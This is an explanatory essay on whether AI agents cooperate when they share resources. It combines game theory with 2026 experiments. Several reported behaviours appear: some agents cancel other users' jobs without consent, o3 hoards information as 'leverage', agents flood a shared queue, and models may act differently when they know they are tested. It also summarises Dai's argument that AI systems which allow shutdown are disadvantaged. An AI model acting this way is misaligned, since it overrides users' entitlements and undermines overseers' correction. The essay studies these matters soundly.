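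Adding a road can make everyone slower. In Dietrich Braess's example, drivers split evenly between two routes and each take an hour and a half. When a shortcut that takes no time to drive is added between the routes, all of them switch to the same two congested stretches, and each takes two hours. Real cities may be further from the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for an upper limit on Singapore's price of anarchy.

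For A and B, the ratio depends on how many resources reproduction takes. If both withhold after spending resources on coordination, they use 190 where 70 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.7. If reproduction takes 20, they use 110, and the ratio is 1.6. When reproduction takes fewer resources, the bargain is easier to break, but less is wasted if both agents break it.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether language models settle at the costly equilibrium. In one of their games, two agents bid for a resource worth 2 to each of them, pay what they bid, and receive shares in proportion. At equilibrium both bid 0.5 and are left with 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but is left with 0.9. Agents running Gemini Pro went to the equilibrium when the instructions told them to consider only the current round. They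 got close to the best joint result over ten rounds when the instructions explained that lower bids would help both and advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. That shows the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, not that it would think of one. In larger groups the method failed if agents saw only the total of all bids, which doesn't reveal who overbid. (The low bids also meant less money for whoever was selling the resource, as with the sellers' agreement, only in reverse.)

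### Contracts and mediators

Agents that cannot rely on a shared future can sign a contract that penalizes a breach. If the contract makes an agent that withholds pay its partner 20, then when B supplies, A ends up with 105 by withholding and 115 by supplying. When B withholds, A ends up with 55 by withholding, since the two penalties cancel, and 65 by supplying. Supplying is better in both cases, even in a single round, and any penalty above 10 has this effect. But someone must detect the breach and collect the penalty, and the resources this takes must be included in *C*. A and B could each spend up to 45 more per round on enforcement before working separately became the better choice.

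A mediator is a third party that agents can authorize to act for them, under a rule everyone can see in advance. For A and B, the rule could be to supply if both have delegated and to withhold otherwise. Under this rule, an agent that delegates cannot end up supplying alone. If B has delegated, A gets 115 by delegating too and at most 55 by staying out.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediation and contracts with repetition and reputation. It tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, including the prisoner's dilemma. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners but saw records of past play. For mediation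 and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players voted on which to use.

The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation.

| Device | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
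| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without any device, the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often cooperated, and selection eliminated it. Being skilled at pursuing their goals therefore did not help advanced agents cooperate in a single round, but the same models cooperated much more once the rules rewarded cooperation.

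Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these devices except the simpler form of reputation, for which they have a slightly weaker result. They also note that defecting throughout remains an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict which outcome will occur. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that breaches gains 1 point and then loses 1 in each later round, so δ must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to hold. δ was actually 0.8, yet agents in the mixed population still fell well short of full cooperation under repetition.

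Reputation did worst, partly because the models read the records badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the later *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts worked better because they state plainly how the incentives have changed, while a model has to interpret a partner's history. He also warns that the study compares particular versions of each device, so another version of reputation might do better.

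The high scores after selection call for some caution, because selection could choose only among six existing models and so didn't test the devices against an agent built to exploit them. The experiment also supplied enforcement and honest mediators without counting the resources they would require. Gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. All three still did better than without contracts.

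Players in CoopEval choose their actions at the same time, whereas *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examines deals in which one side has to deliver first. Two agents cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square, and each starts with chips of mainly one colour. An agent can promise to supply chips for its partner's later moves and then break the promise. Agents could also negotiate a contract before the game, which either a program enforced or another language model interpreted during play. These contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Agents did poorly when only one of them needed help and the other, able to finish alone, had to be given a reason to deal.

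### Programs that read each other

Software agents may be able to make promises in a way people can't, by showing each other the code that determines their choices. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose A and B both submit this program: *if the other program is identical to this one, supply; otherwise, withhold*. The programs match, so both supply and each agent has 115. If B submits anything else, A's program withholds, and B has at most 55. Neither agent gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium without repetition, penalties or a mediator.

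The two programs must be identical character for character, so a program with one extra space would fail the comparison even if it behaved the same way. Later researchers have tried to make programs respond to each other's behavior instead of their exact text.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that supplies if it can prove mathematically that the other program will supply to it. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that both supply. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs supply". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and supply, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this,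 so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs supply.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that supplies with some small probability and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but at every level there is a chance that one supplies without simulating, which ends the chain. If that probability is 10%, the chain is ten levels long on average. The program behaves like tit for tat in a single round. Reading and simulating the other program takes computation, and *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* analyses a version of the game in which longer computation reduces the payoff.

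Reading each other's code does not guarantee a fair result either. Tennenholtz proved that programs that do this can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents, including bargains almost as lopsided as the fee of 40.

Language models can already often tell from a program's code whether it will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate throughout ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names, and 84% when every name was scrambled. If A and B each misjudged the other's program 12% of the time and withheld when they did, they would still have about 108 each on average, so errors of this size need not ruin a bargain.

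But understanding a program does not make its owner cooperative. The researchers also had agents running the model Kimi-K2 write and revise programs over ten rounds, with instructions to be cooperative, to be deceptive or just to maximise their score. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told just to maximise their score displaced both.

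*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced code with short documents in ordinary language. Each player published its strategy, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents to decide whether the first player would split a sum of money equally or keep it all. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with players that would share with it came first. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. The runner-up shared with only three of the nine, including itself, because it also punished players that were generous to takers. Players in this game cannot depart from their published strategies, because the language model applies them. The result would not hold if an agent could publish one strategy and follow another, or, in the case of code, if nobody could check which program was running.

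Agents may not need to see each other's code if they know that they think alike. Suppose the chance that B makes the same choice as A is *s*. If A treats its own choice as evidence of B's, it expects 45 + 70*s* from supplying and 125 − 70*s* from withholding, so it should supply when *s* is above 57%. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because A's choice doesn't cause B's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models that were told how similar they were to the other player. The effect on cooperation varied greatly between models, and cooperation became much harder with more than two players. According to Tewolde, arbitrary similarity scores had much the same effect as scores from a meaningful test, which would make the signal easy to fake.

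### Merging goals

The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested a more radical solution, in which AI systems combine their goals and become a single agent. This might let them coordinate with far fewer resources than people need. If A and B each have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the system wants it, they could build a successor that pursues a weighted average of both functions. The merged agent would have no reason to withhold X from itself and no partner to monitor, so it could use the single agent's 40 instead of 70, apart from the resources needed to merge.

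Dai concluded from this that systems that can merge would have little need for laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people should not count on sharing the protection of those laws. Dai also concluded that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which could put the safer system at a disadvantage.

Critics doubted that anyone could extract and combine the goals of advanced AI systems. A neural network may behave as if it were maximising something, even though whatever encodes that goal is mixed in with the rest of what it has learned. Dai replied that systems wouldn't need to write their goals as formulas, only to isolate the parts of the network that encode them. He added that if only some designs allowed this, systems that could merge would tend to outcompete those that couldn't. His prediction depends on such designs being possible,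 and nobody has shown that a highly capable system with a separable goal can be built.

The weights would be a problem even if the goals were separable. Suppose the merged agent weighs both goals equally, but a unit of resources adds 3 to the score for A's goal if spent there and only 1 to the score for B's goal if spent there instead. The agent will spend everything on A's goal. B should foresee this and insist on a different formula, which brings back the bargaining that the merger was supposed to replace.

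Every arrangement that relies on punishment also faces the objection that a cheater may not be recognised later. People have bodies, which makes it hard for them to cheat and vanish, but a program can copy itself to another machine and come back under a new name. Wyse and colleagues make a similar point about today's agents, which may lack a stable reputation because users can start and stop them at will. In the running case, suppose that after a breach B recognises A only one time in ten and otherwise deals with it as before. The expected loss from a breach then falls to a tenth of what it was, and the lowest δ that sustains the bargain rises from 0.18 to 0.69.

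Agents can get round this with a deposit. If A leaves more than 10 with a third party and forfeits it by withholding X, A loses by cheating even if nobody ever finds A again. The third party must be trustworthy and able to tell whether A supplied X.

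## Test agents that have separate interests and share resources

Repeated dealings, contracts and readable code can each make it worthwhile for A and B to keep their bargain. Only experiments can show whether real agents collect what such a bargain offers. One way to score them is by the share of the joint surplus they obtain:

share obtained = (result with cooperation − result without it) / (best possible result − result without it)

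A and B have a combined 140 if they work separately and 230 if they cooperate perfectly, a surplus of 90. If misunderstandings leave them with 185, they have obtained half the surplus. The share is negative if trying to cooperate leaves them with less than 140.

In most of the team experiments described earlier, the agents shared a goal. Agents that serve different users must also decide whose work takes priority when the users want more of a resource than is available.

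### One agent for everybody or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this problem in 77 scenarios. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages, and those that could not give an idea of what agents achieve without a joint plan.

The scenarios belong to four environments:

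- a computing budget, where agents for 4 to 16 researchers run jobs overnight on an allowance of tokens too small for all of them
- a release queue, where four agents each try to get a software fix tested and merged before a deadline, with only one or two machines to run the tests
- a clinic, where 17 to 52 agents take calls from patients and must move routine appointments to make room for urgent ones
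- personal assistants, where 4, 8 or 16 agents arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has made a particular request, such as having only side dishes so that the others can eat well

The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The last row shows how often the final order or booking respected the user's request.

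| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In the computing task, silent teams reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Exchanging messages let the Opus 5 team obtain (30 − 7)/(100 − 7), or about 25%, of the available surplus, and the Sonnet 5 team about 10%. The coordinators obtained 61% and 31%. The teams that exchanged messages therefore gained from cooperating, but missed most of the possible gain.

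Messages did not always help. In the clinic, silent teams did as well as or better than talking teams with four of the five models tested. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81% of the time and talking teams 69.5%. Every agent could read and write notes on patients' records, so even silent teams could share what they knew.

Talking teams of Opus 5 agents also used more tokens than all the other arrangements combined. One run through 74 of the scenarios took them about 3.4 billion tokens, out of the 5.4 billion needed to run every arrangement once.

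### Where the value went

In one of the computing scenarios, a team can lose nearly all its work without anybody behaving badly. Four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically within the first 25 minutes, and together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If no agent steps in, the budget runs out after just over five hours, when jobs that take 15 hours are about a third done. An agent that stopped the right jobs early could save enough tokens to finish all 40 jobs that one researcher needs for a launch review, plus five of another's. A third researcher, whose jobs need 90 million tokens, has said that Friday would be fine.

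Some agent has to do the stopping, but few agents in the largest teams took any action. The share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues linked the lower scores of larger teams to this inactivity, to late starts and especially to tokens spent on jobs that never finished. These are associations, since the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

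Some agents did step in by cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without those users' agreement. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because stopping one user's job was better for the group than letting every job fail.

In the clinic, the facts about one patient could be spread over several calls. For example, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's routine blood test. In another call, his daughter asks about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on metronidazole, an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin. An agent must connect the two calls to realise that he needs the test today. When the facts were split across calls, the GPT-5.6-sol coordinator succeeded with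 92.6% of patients and the team with 56.9%. When patients gave all the facts in one call, the coordinator succeeded with 96.8% and the team with 92.8%.

Poor communication doesn't explain all the failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient when facts were scattered, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run. Often that agent had booked the patient for a later day, although the clinic's rules required it to move a routine appointment to make room.

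The personal assistants usually sent the necessary messages, but often too late. In 94 to 99% of completed runs, someone told the agent placing the order about the special request. But in only 47 to 67% of runs did that agent have the request in its context when it ordered, because messages arrived between turns and it could check out before its next turn began. Agents that had the request in context respected it 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 19 to 36% for those that didn't.

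### What closed the gap

Different remedies worked in different environments. In the computing task, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version with a lead did better than the leaderless team, and when the instructions also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator. In the hardest release-queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38%. With no lead, telling the agents which fixes the release manager considered most important raised the result to 97%.

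The personal assistants did better when the ordering system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed. Of the Opus 5 runs, 45.5% succeeded when repeated without changes and 73.1% succeeded with the new rule. Letting only a designated lead place the order made almost no difference.

In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to act on information from somebody else's call, to finish the booking before ending the call, and not to send an urgent patient away with advice or a later date. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%.

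But the coordinators never received those instructions. Most of the advice would have helped a single agent too, so the result doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator. The other two comparisons have the same weakness. In the computing task, the lead was told to put tokens where they did the most good and not aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." The release-queue coordinator didn't know the manager's order of priority.

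The choice of clinic scenarios also favoured the coordinators, because during development the researchers kept those in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time. That makes sense for isolating coordination problems, but the size of the gap may not hold for clinics in general.

### When helping costs nothing

When a budget is too small, every user has something to lose. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this source of conflict. Ten agents, all running the same model, worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four of 100 pieces of information. A public directory showed which agents held which pieces. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

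In the example of A and B, an agent would now lose 0 instead of 10 by running a capacity for its partner, so neither would gain by withholding help, even in a single round. A purely selfish agent would also have no reason to help, but these agents are instructed to maximise the total, so they should help. The maximum was taken to be 204 tasks, the number completed by a simple program that asks every holder for what it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately.

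To find out whether agents were unwilling or unable, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the agents only had to send what others asked for and submit their finished tasks, so a low score suggested that they were withholding. When a program sent everything requested, a low score suggested that the agents had trouble asking or submitting. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the maximum.

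| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly if others supplied the information, but it shared little itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for information and submitting work.

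The private notes that the agents wrote before acting support this reading of o3. About 39% of them contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. (Such notes do not always reveal why a model acts as it does.)

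The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. It answered 95% of the requests it received in ordinary play, but its score fell by two-thirds when a program made the requests instead. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have scored lower because it handled the volume of requests badly.

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. Spelling out the steps (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task nearly tripled o3's. Hiding other agents' earnings, since seeing them might have encouraged rivalry, helped some models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half the maximum, although the game's best strategy can be stated in one sentence.

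### Cooperation that wastes resources

Agents can also cooperate when it would be better not to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents each had 40 units and could contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a known probability *p*. Meeting the target with equal contributions leaves each agent with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above one half.

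Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every level of risk above zero. At a 10% risk, this left each agent with 20, whereas contributing nothing would have left it with 36 on average. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice would leave them with more at a given risk, but they kept contributing as before.

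The instructions said that the group must reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but removing the moral language or the hint changed little. When the instructions said instead that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. A researcher who tested these models only at high risk would have concluded that they cooperate sensibly.

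*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tested five small language models that had to earn the computing they used. Every token used up some of an agent's energy, and larger models used more per token. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, and one that ran out shut down until another agent donated some. Each run lasted 30 simulated days. In the competitive version, each agent was told to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative version, to maximise the total. The table shows averages over five runs.

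| Model | Days active, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Energy earned per unit spent, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Cooperation kept the two larger models running longer. They used more energy than they earned, and the smaller models donated energy to them, sometimes running out themselves as a result. The five agents were active for a combined 112 days per run under cooperation and 109 under competition, so the donations mostly moved activity from efficient agents to inefficient ones.

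Part of the fall in efficiency may come from how energy use was counted. Gemma's energy use per day rose by about half under cooperation even though it attempted far fewer questions, which suggests that donated energy counted as used. But Nemotron, which rarely donated, also became less efficient, because it attempted more hard questions and often got them wrong.

The result also depends on the price of computing. When Hansen and colleagues charged all models the same amount per token, no agent ran out or donated, and three of the five were more efficient under cooperation than under competition.

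Another variant tested whether discussion saves more resources than it uses. Agents normally began each day by recommending actions to one another. This used tokens but helped them avoid attempting the same question and splitting the reward. Without the discussion, these clashes rose from 8.6 to 21.4 per run in the cooperative version, but all five agents earned more energy per unit used, because talking had used more energy than the clashes wasted. Five runs of small models leave a lot of room for chance, but this is the right kind of comparison because it counts both the resources talking uses and those it saves.

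### Crowding a scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents that could not talk to each other repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and those that had held back scored a point. Otherwise, those that had used it scored a point. The agents saw how many had tried in recent rounds but did not know the resource's capacity.

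Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication. The simplest had identical agents that neither learned nor adapted. The more sophisticated ones had agents that ran on different language models and learned from past scores. At the highest level, agents also tended to form groups with similar agents. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. When it could serve more, the most sophisticated populations did best and hardly ever overloaded it.

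This happens because learning agents tend to move together. At the top level, they usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus one agent on its own. A whole group can use a resource with room for four, but it overloads one with room for two whenever its members move together. When there was room for only one, this population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet some of its members did very well individually.

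The word "intelligence" in the title needs care. The language models had between 124 and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and what Johnson added was variety, learning and grouping, not better reasoning. The simplest population also had an advantage, because each of its agents tried with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With room for one among seven, that means trying one time in seven, which overloads the resource in

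1 − (6/7)⁷ − (6/7)⁶ ≈ 26%

of rounds. A designer who knows the capacity can set this probability in advance. The experiment therefore partly shows the value of knowing how much there is to share.

Larger models have not clearly done better. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had commercial models play a similar game and found that they often did worse than agents that flipped coins. They also found that overload was more frequent with more capable agents.

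In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. As in the patent race described earlier, if slots go to whoever asks most often, each agent gains by asking more, but when all of them do so, nobody's chances improve and the extra requests are wasted. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue. These figures come from a single run, so they don't show how common such extreme waste is.

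### Are more capable models more cooperative?

General capability, as measured by a public ranking, had almost no relation to group performance among the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested (a correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match). With so few models, only a strong relation would have been detectable. The data as a whole don't show that more capable models cooperate less, despite the striking contrast between o3 and o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best, was one of the leading models of its time.

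The results for the newer models in *Worse Together* are similarly mixed. Opus 5 beat the smaller Sonnet 5 in the computing task, both as a coordinator and as a team. But in the clinic task, when patients gave all their information in one call, the Sonnet 5 team succeeded 85% of the time and the Opus 5 team 71%.

More capable agents seem to understand one another better. As described earlier, Anthropic's most capable model did far better than its others at combining facts scattered across a group. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to make decisions using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The agent was not warned that a scout might be unreliable. Newer models were better at working out whom to ignore. An agent with this skill is harder to cheat, so it needs fewer resources to check a partner's work.

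An agent can understand others without being willing to help them, and willingness varies greatly between models from different developers. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports how often agents contributed to a common pot without communication or enforcement. Claude agents contributed every time, GPT-4o and Gemini nearly always, DeepSeek 64% of the time, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain so wide a range, and training and instructions probably matter more. The recent models in CoopEval also defected almost every time in a single round but cooperated much more under contracts, so the same model can cooperate rarely or often depending on the rules.

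Trivedi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that better models alone will not change this. They imagine three competing booking systems on a Friday evening in San Francisco. Each secures tables for its users by making phantom bookings, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although every system does its job well, prices rise and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

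AI systems learn from fixed data, but the world responds to them once they are in use. The harder a system exploits a past pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears. More capable systems make this worse because they exploit patterns more thoroughly and provoke larger changes. They may then push everybody into a worse arrangement that is hard to leave.

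A sceptic could answer that a sufficiently capable system would foresee those reactions. Trivedi and colleagues partly exclude this by definition, because their limiting case is a system that can predict everything except the response to its own use. Such a system would struggle with partners who respond. How closely real systems resemble it depends on their training. Training agents alongside others that learn and push back, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend, may produce a different kind of system. Their definition of cooperation is also broad enough to include competition that helps a society settle on good arrangements.

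The argument gives a reason why agents that are good at tasks may not necessarily be good at getting along with others, though it does not establish that capable agents will fail to cooperate. In the experiments, neither willingness to cooperate nor group results have risen reliably with capability, which is consistent with the argument.

### What artificial games can and cannot show

Cecilia Elena Tilli's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (Cooperative AI Foundation, November 2025) gives several reasons to distrust games such as the prisoner's dilemma as evidence about advanced agents. The games are much simpler than real situations. Small changes in wording can alter a language model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same, and the model's training data probably includes material about these games. Current agents are not very strategic, so they may cooperate because they fail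 to notice a chance to take advantage. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently outside the test.

The pool experiment supports the third point. Agents that contribute when there is no loss to prevent are not weighing costs and benefits, so their contributions at high risk are weak evidence of how a more calculating successor would behave. Developers could also train that successor for other purposes. The experiment also has the wording problem, since one sentence about what mattered to the agent changed how much most models contributed when the risk was zero.

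More realistic tasks avoid some of these difficulties. Agents can't recall a famous solution for sharing a calendar or computing budget, and Paliskara and colleagues scored outcomes that users would care about. But the users were invented, the runs were short, and nobody lost money or customers. The agents also had little chance to build the reputations and habits that make cooperation easier among people, so results under real conditions could be better or worse.

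How long a result stays relevant depends on what caused it. o3's private bargaining may disappear with the next round of training. An ordering system that lets an agent check out before reading its messages will cause trouble for better models too, until somebody changes it. And if agents can request a scarce slot without penalty, a more capable agent may learn to send requests faster.

A single clear failure counts against the claim that capable agents always collect the available surplus, even if other models behave differently. Agents that could do the work almost perfectly and had instructions to help one another for free still withheld what their partners needed. Dismissing o3 as not advanced enough would raise the same problem as dismissing the psychopaths did in 2010.

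Tilli proposes separately measuring each property that affects whether agents cooperate, using many different tasks. These properties include how much an agent values the future, whether it keeps commitments that have come to hurt its interests, whether it prefers to end up ahead of others, and how easily others can exploit it. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact. Researchers would then use simulated games to check predictions based on these measurements.

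Researchers would first measure δ, the weight A and B each give to the next round. If both had a δ of 0.5, theory predicts that they could sustain their bargain when reproducing a capacity costs 60, which requires a δ of at least 0.18, but not when it costs 20, which requires at least 0.67. If they broke the bargain in the first case anyway, the researchers would look for another cause, such as a misread message or a wish to come out ahead.

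## Allow for one agent being much stronger

So far, A and B have been equals, and the worst either could do was withhold a capacity from the other. People who hope cooperation will protect them from advanced AI are thinking of a case where one agent does everything better than the other and may be able to take whatever the other has.

### Trade between unequal agents

Even when one agent is much stronger, the theory of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect trade. According to this theory, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at producing everything. They gain because they differ in how much of one good each must give up to make another.

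In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, a human uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. With the energy needed for one video, the human could make one hamburger and the AI could make four. Suppose the human makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The human uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make two hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make a video. Both are better off at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

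This answers the participants in the 2010 discussion who asked why an AI should cooperate with something that can do only what the AI can do itself. But the AI saves only 10 joules per video, which a laptop uses in about a fifth of a second. If asking for the video, waiting for it and checking it uses more than 10 joules, the AI should make its own.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) sets a stricter condition for trade in a model of two agents that can each produce for themselves or buy from the other. In this model, an agent should buy only if doing so at least doubles its marginal utility, the benefit it gets from a little more of what it uses. If we measure that benefit in goods per joule, Armstrong's exchange rate of two hamburgers per video just meets this condition for both agents. At three hamburgers per video, the AI would use 15 joules to get a video it could make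 with 20. That saving is enough to justify trade in Ricardo's theory, but not in this model.

### What the theorem assumes

In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If each specialises, they can produce more together, and a country that doesn't like the price can go back to making both goods. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the promise of mutual gain depends on this right to refuse, because trade is only promised to leave each party better off than it would be if left alone.

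In the essay's next example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator still has reason to use comparative advantage to divide cloth and wine production efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese are no longer guaranteed to benefit. Whether they do depends on what the dictator wants, because their outside option is now death instead of self-sufficiency.

Applied to an AI and people, the argument for peaceful trade needs three assumptions:

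- property is secure, so the stronger party can't take what it would otherwise buy
- the weaker party continues to exist, whatever it earns
- trading uses fewer resources than it saves

Armstrong's example satisfies the last of these only if a trade costs the AI less than 10 joules. The other two are more contentious.

### When work doesn't pay for its upkeep

Horses are the usual example of a partner that came to cost more to keep than its work was worth. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, as engines replaced them. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that the world's horse population has fallen by 40% since 1890, and Europe's by 90%. It concludes more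 generally that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone will be paid.

Ricardo's theory never covered horses, because they did not choose to trade with their owners and could not leave to live on their own. People who kept their land, by contrast, could still feed themselves, however little an AI offered for their work.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn in an economy where computing can do every kind of work. Computing is limited at any given time, so computing used for one job can't be used for another. A person who does a job frees the computing it would have taken, and in a competitive market their pay cannot exceed what that computing is worth. Suppose reproducing a translator's daily work takes 50 units of computing, and each unit would add $2 to output elsewhere. The translator can then earn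 up to $100 a day. If better software cuts the requirement to 5 units, the limit falls to $10.

The reproduction cost limits what the stronger agent will pay. Restrepo assumes that this cost eventually stops falling at some level above zero. He concludes that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, even though labour's share of total income would shrink towards zero. If he is right about the level, the horses' case looks less relevant, but it looks more relevant if reproduction gets much cheaper than he expects or if the things people need become more expensive. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that the economist Noah Smith, who defends the comparative-advantage argument, accepts that such a price rise is possible. AI could compete with people for a scarce resource such as energy, and its owners might bid the price beyond what people can afford.

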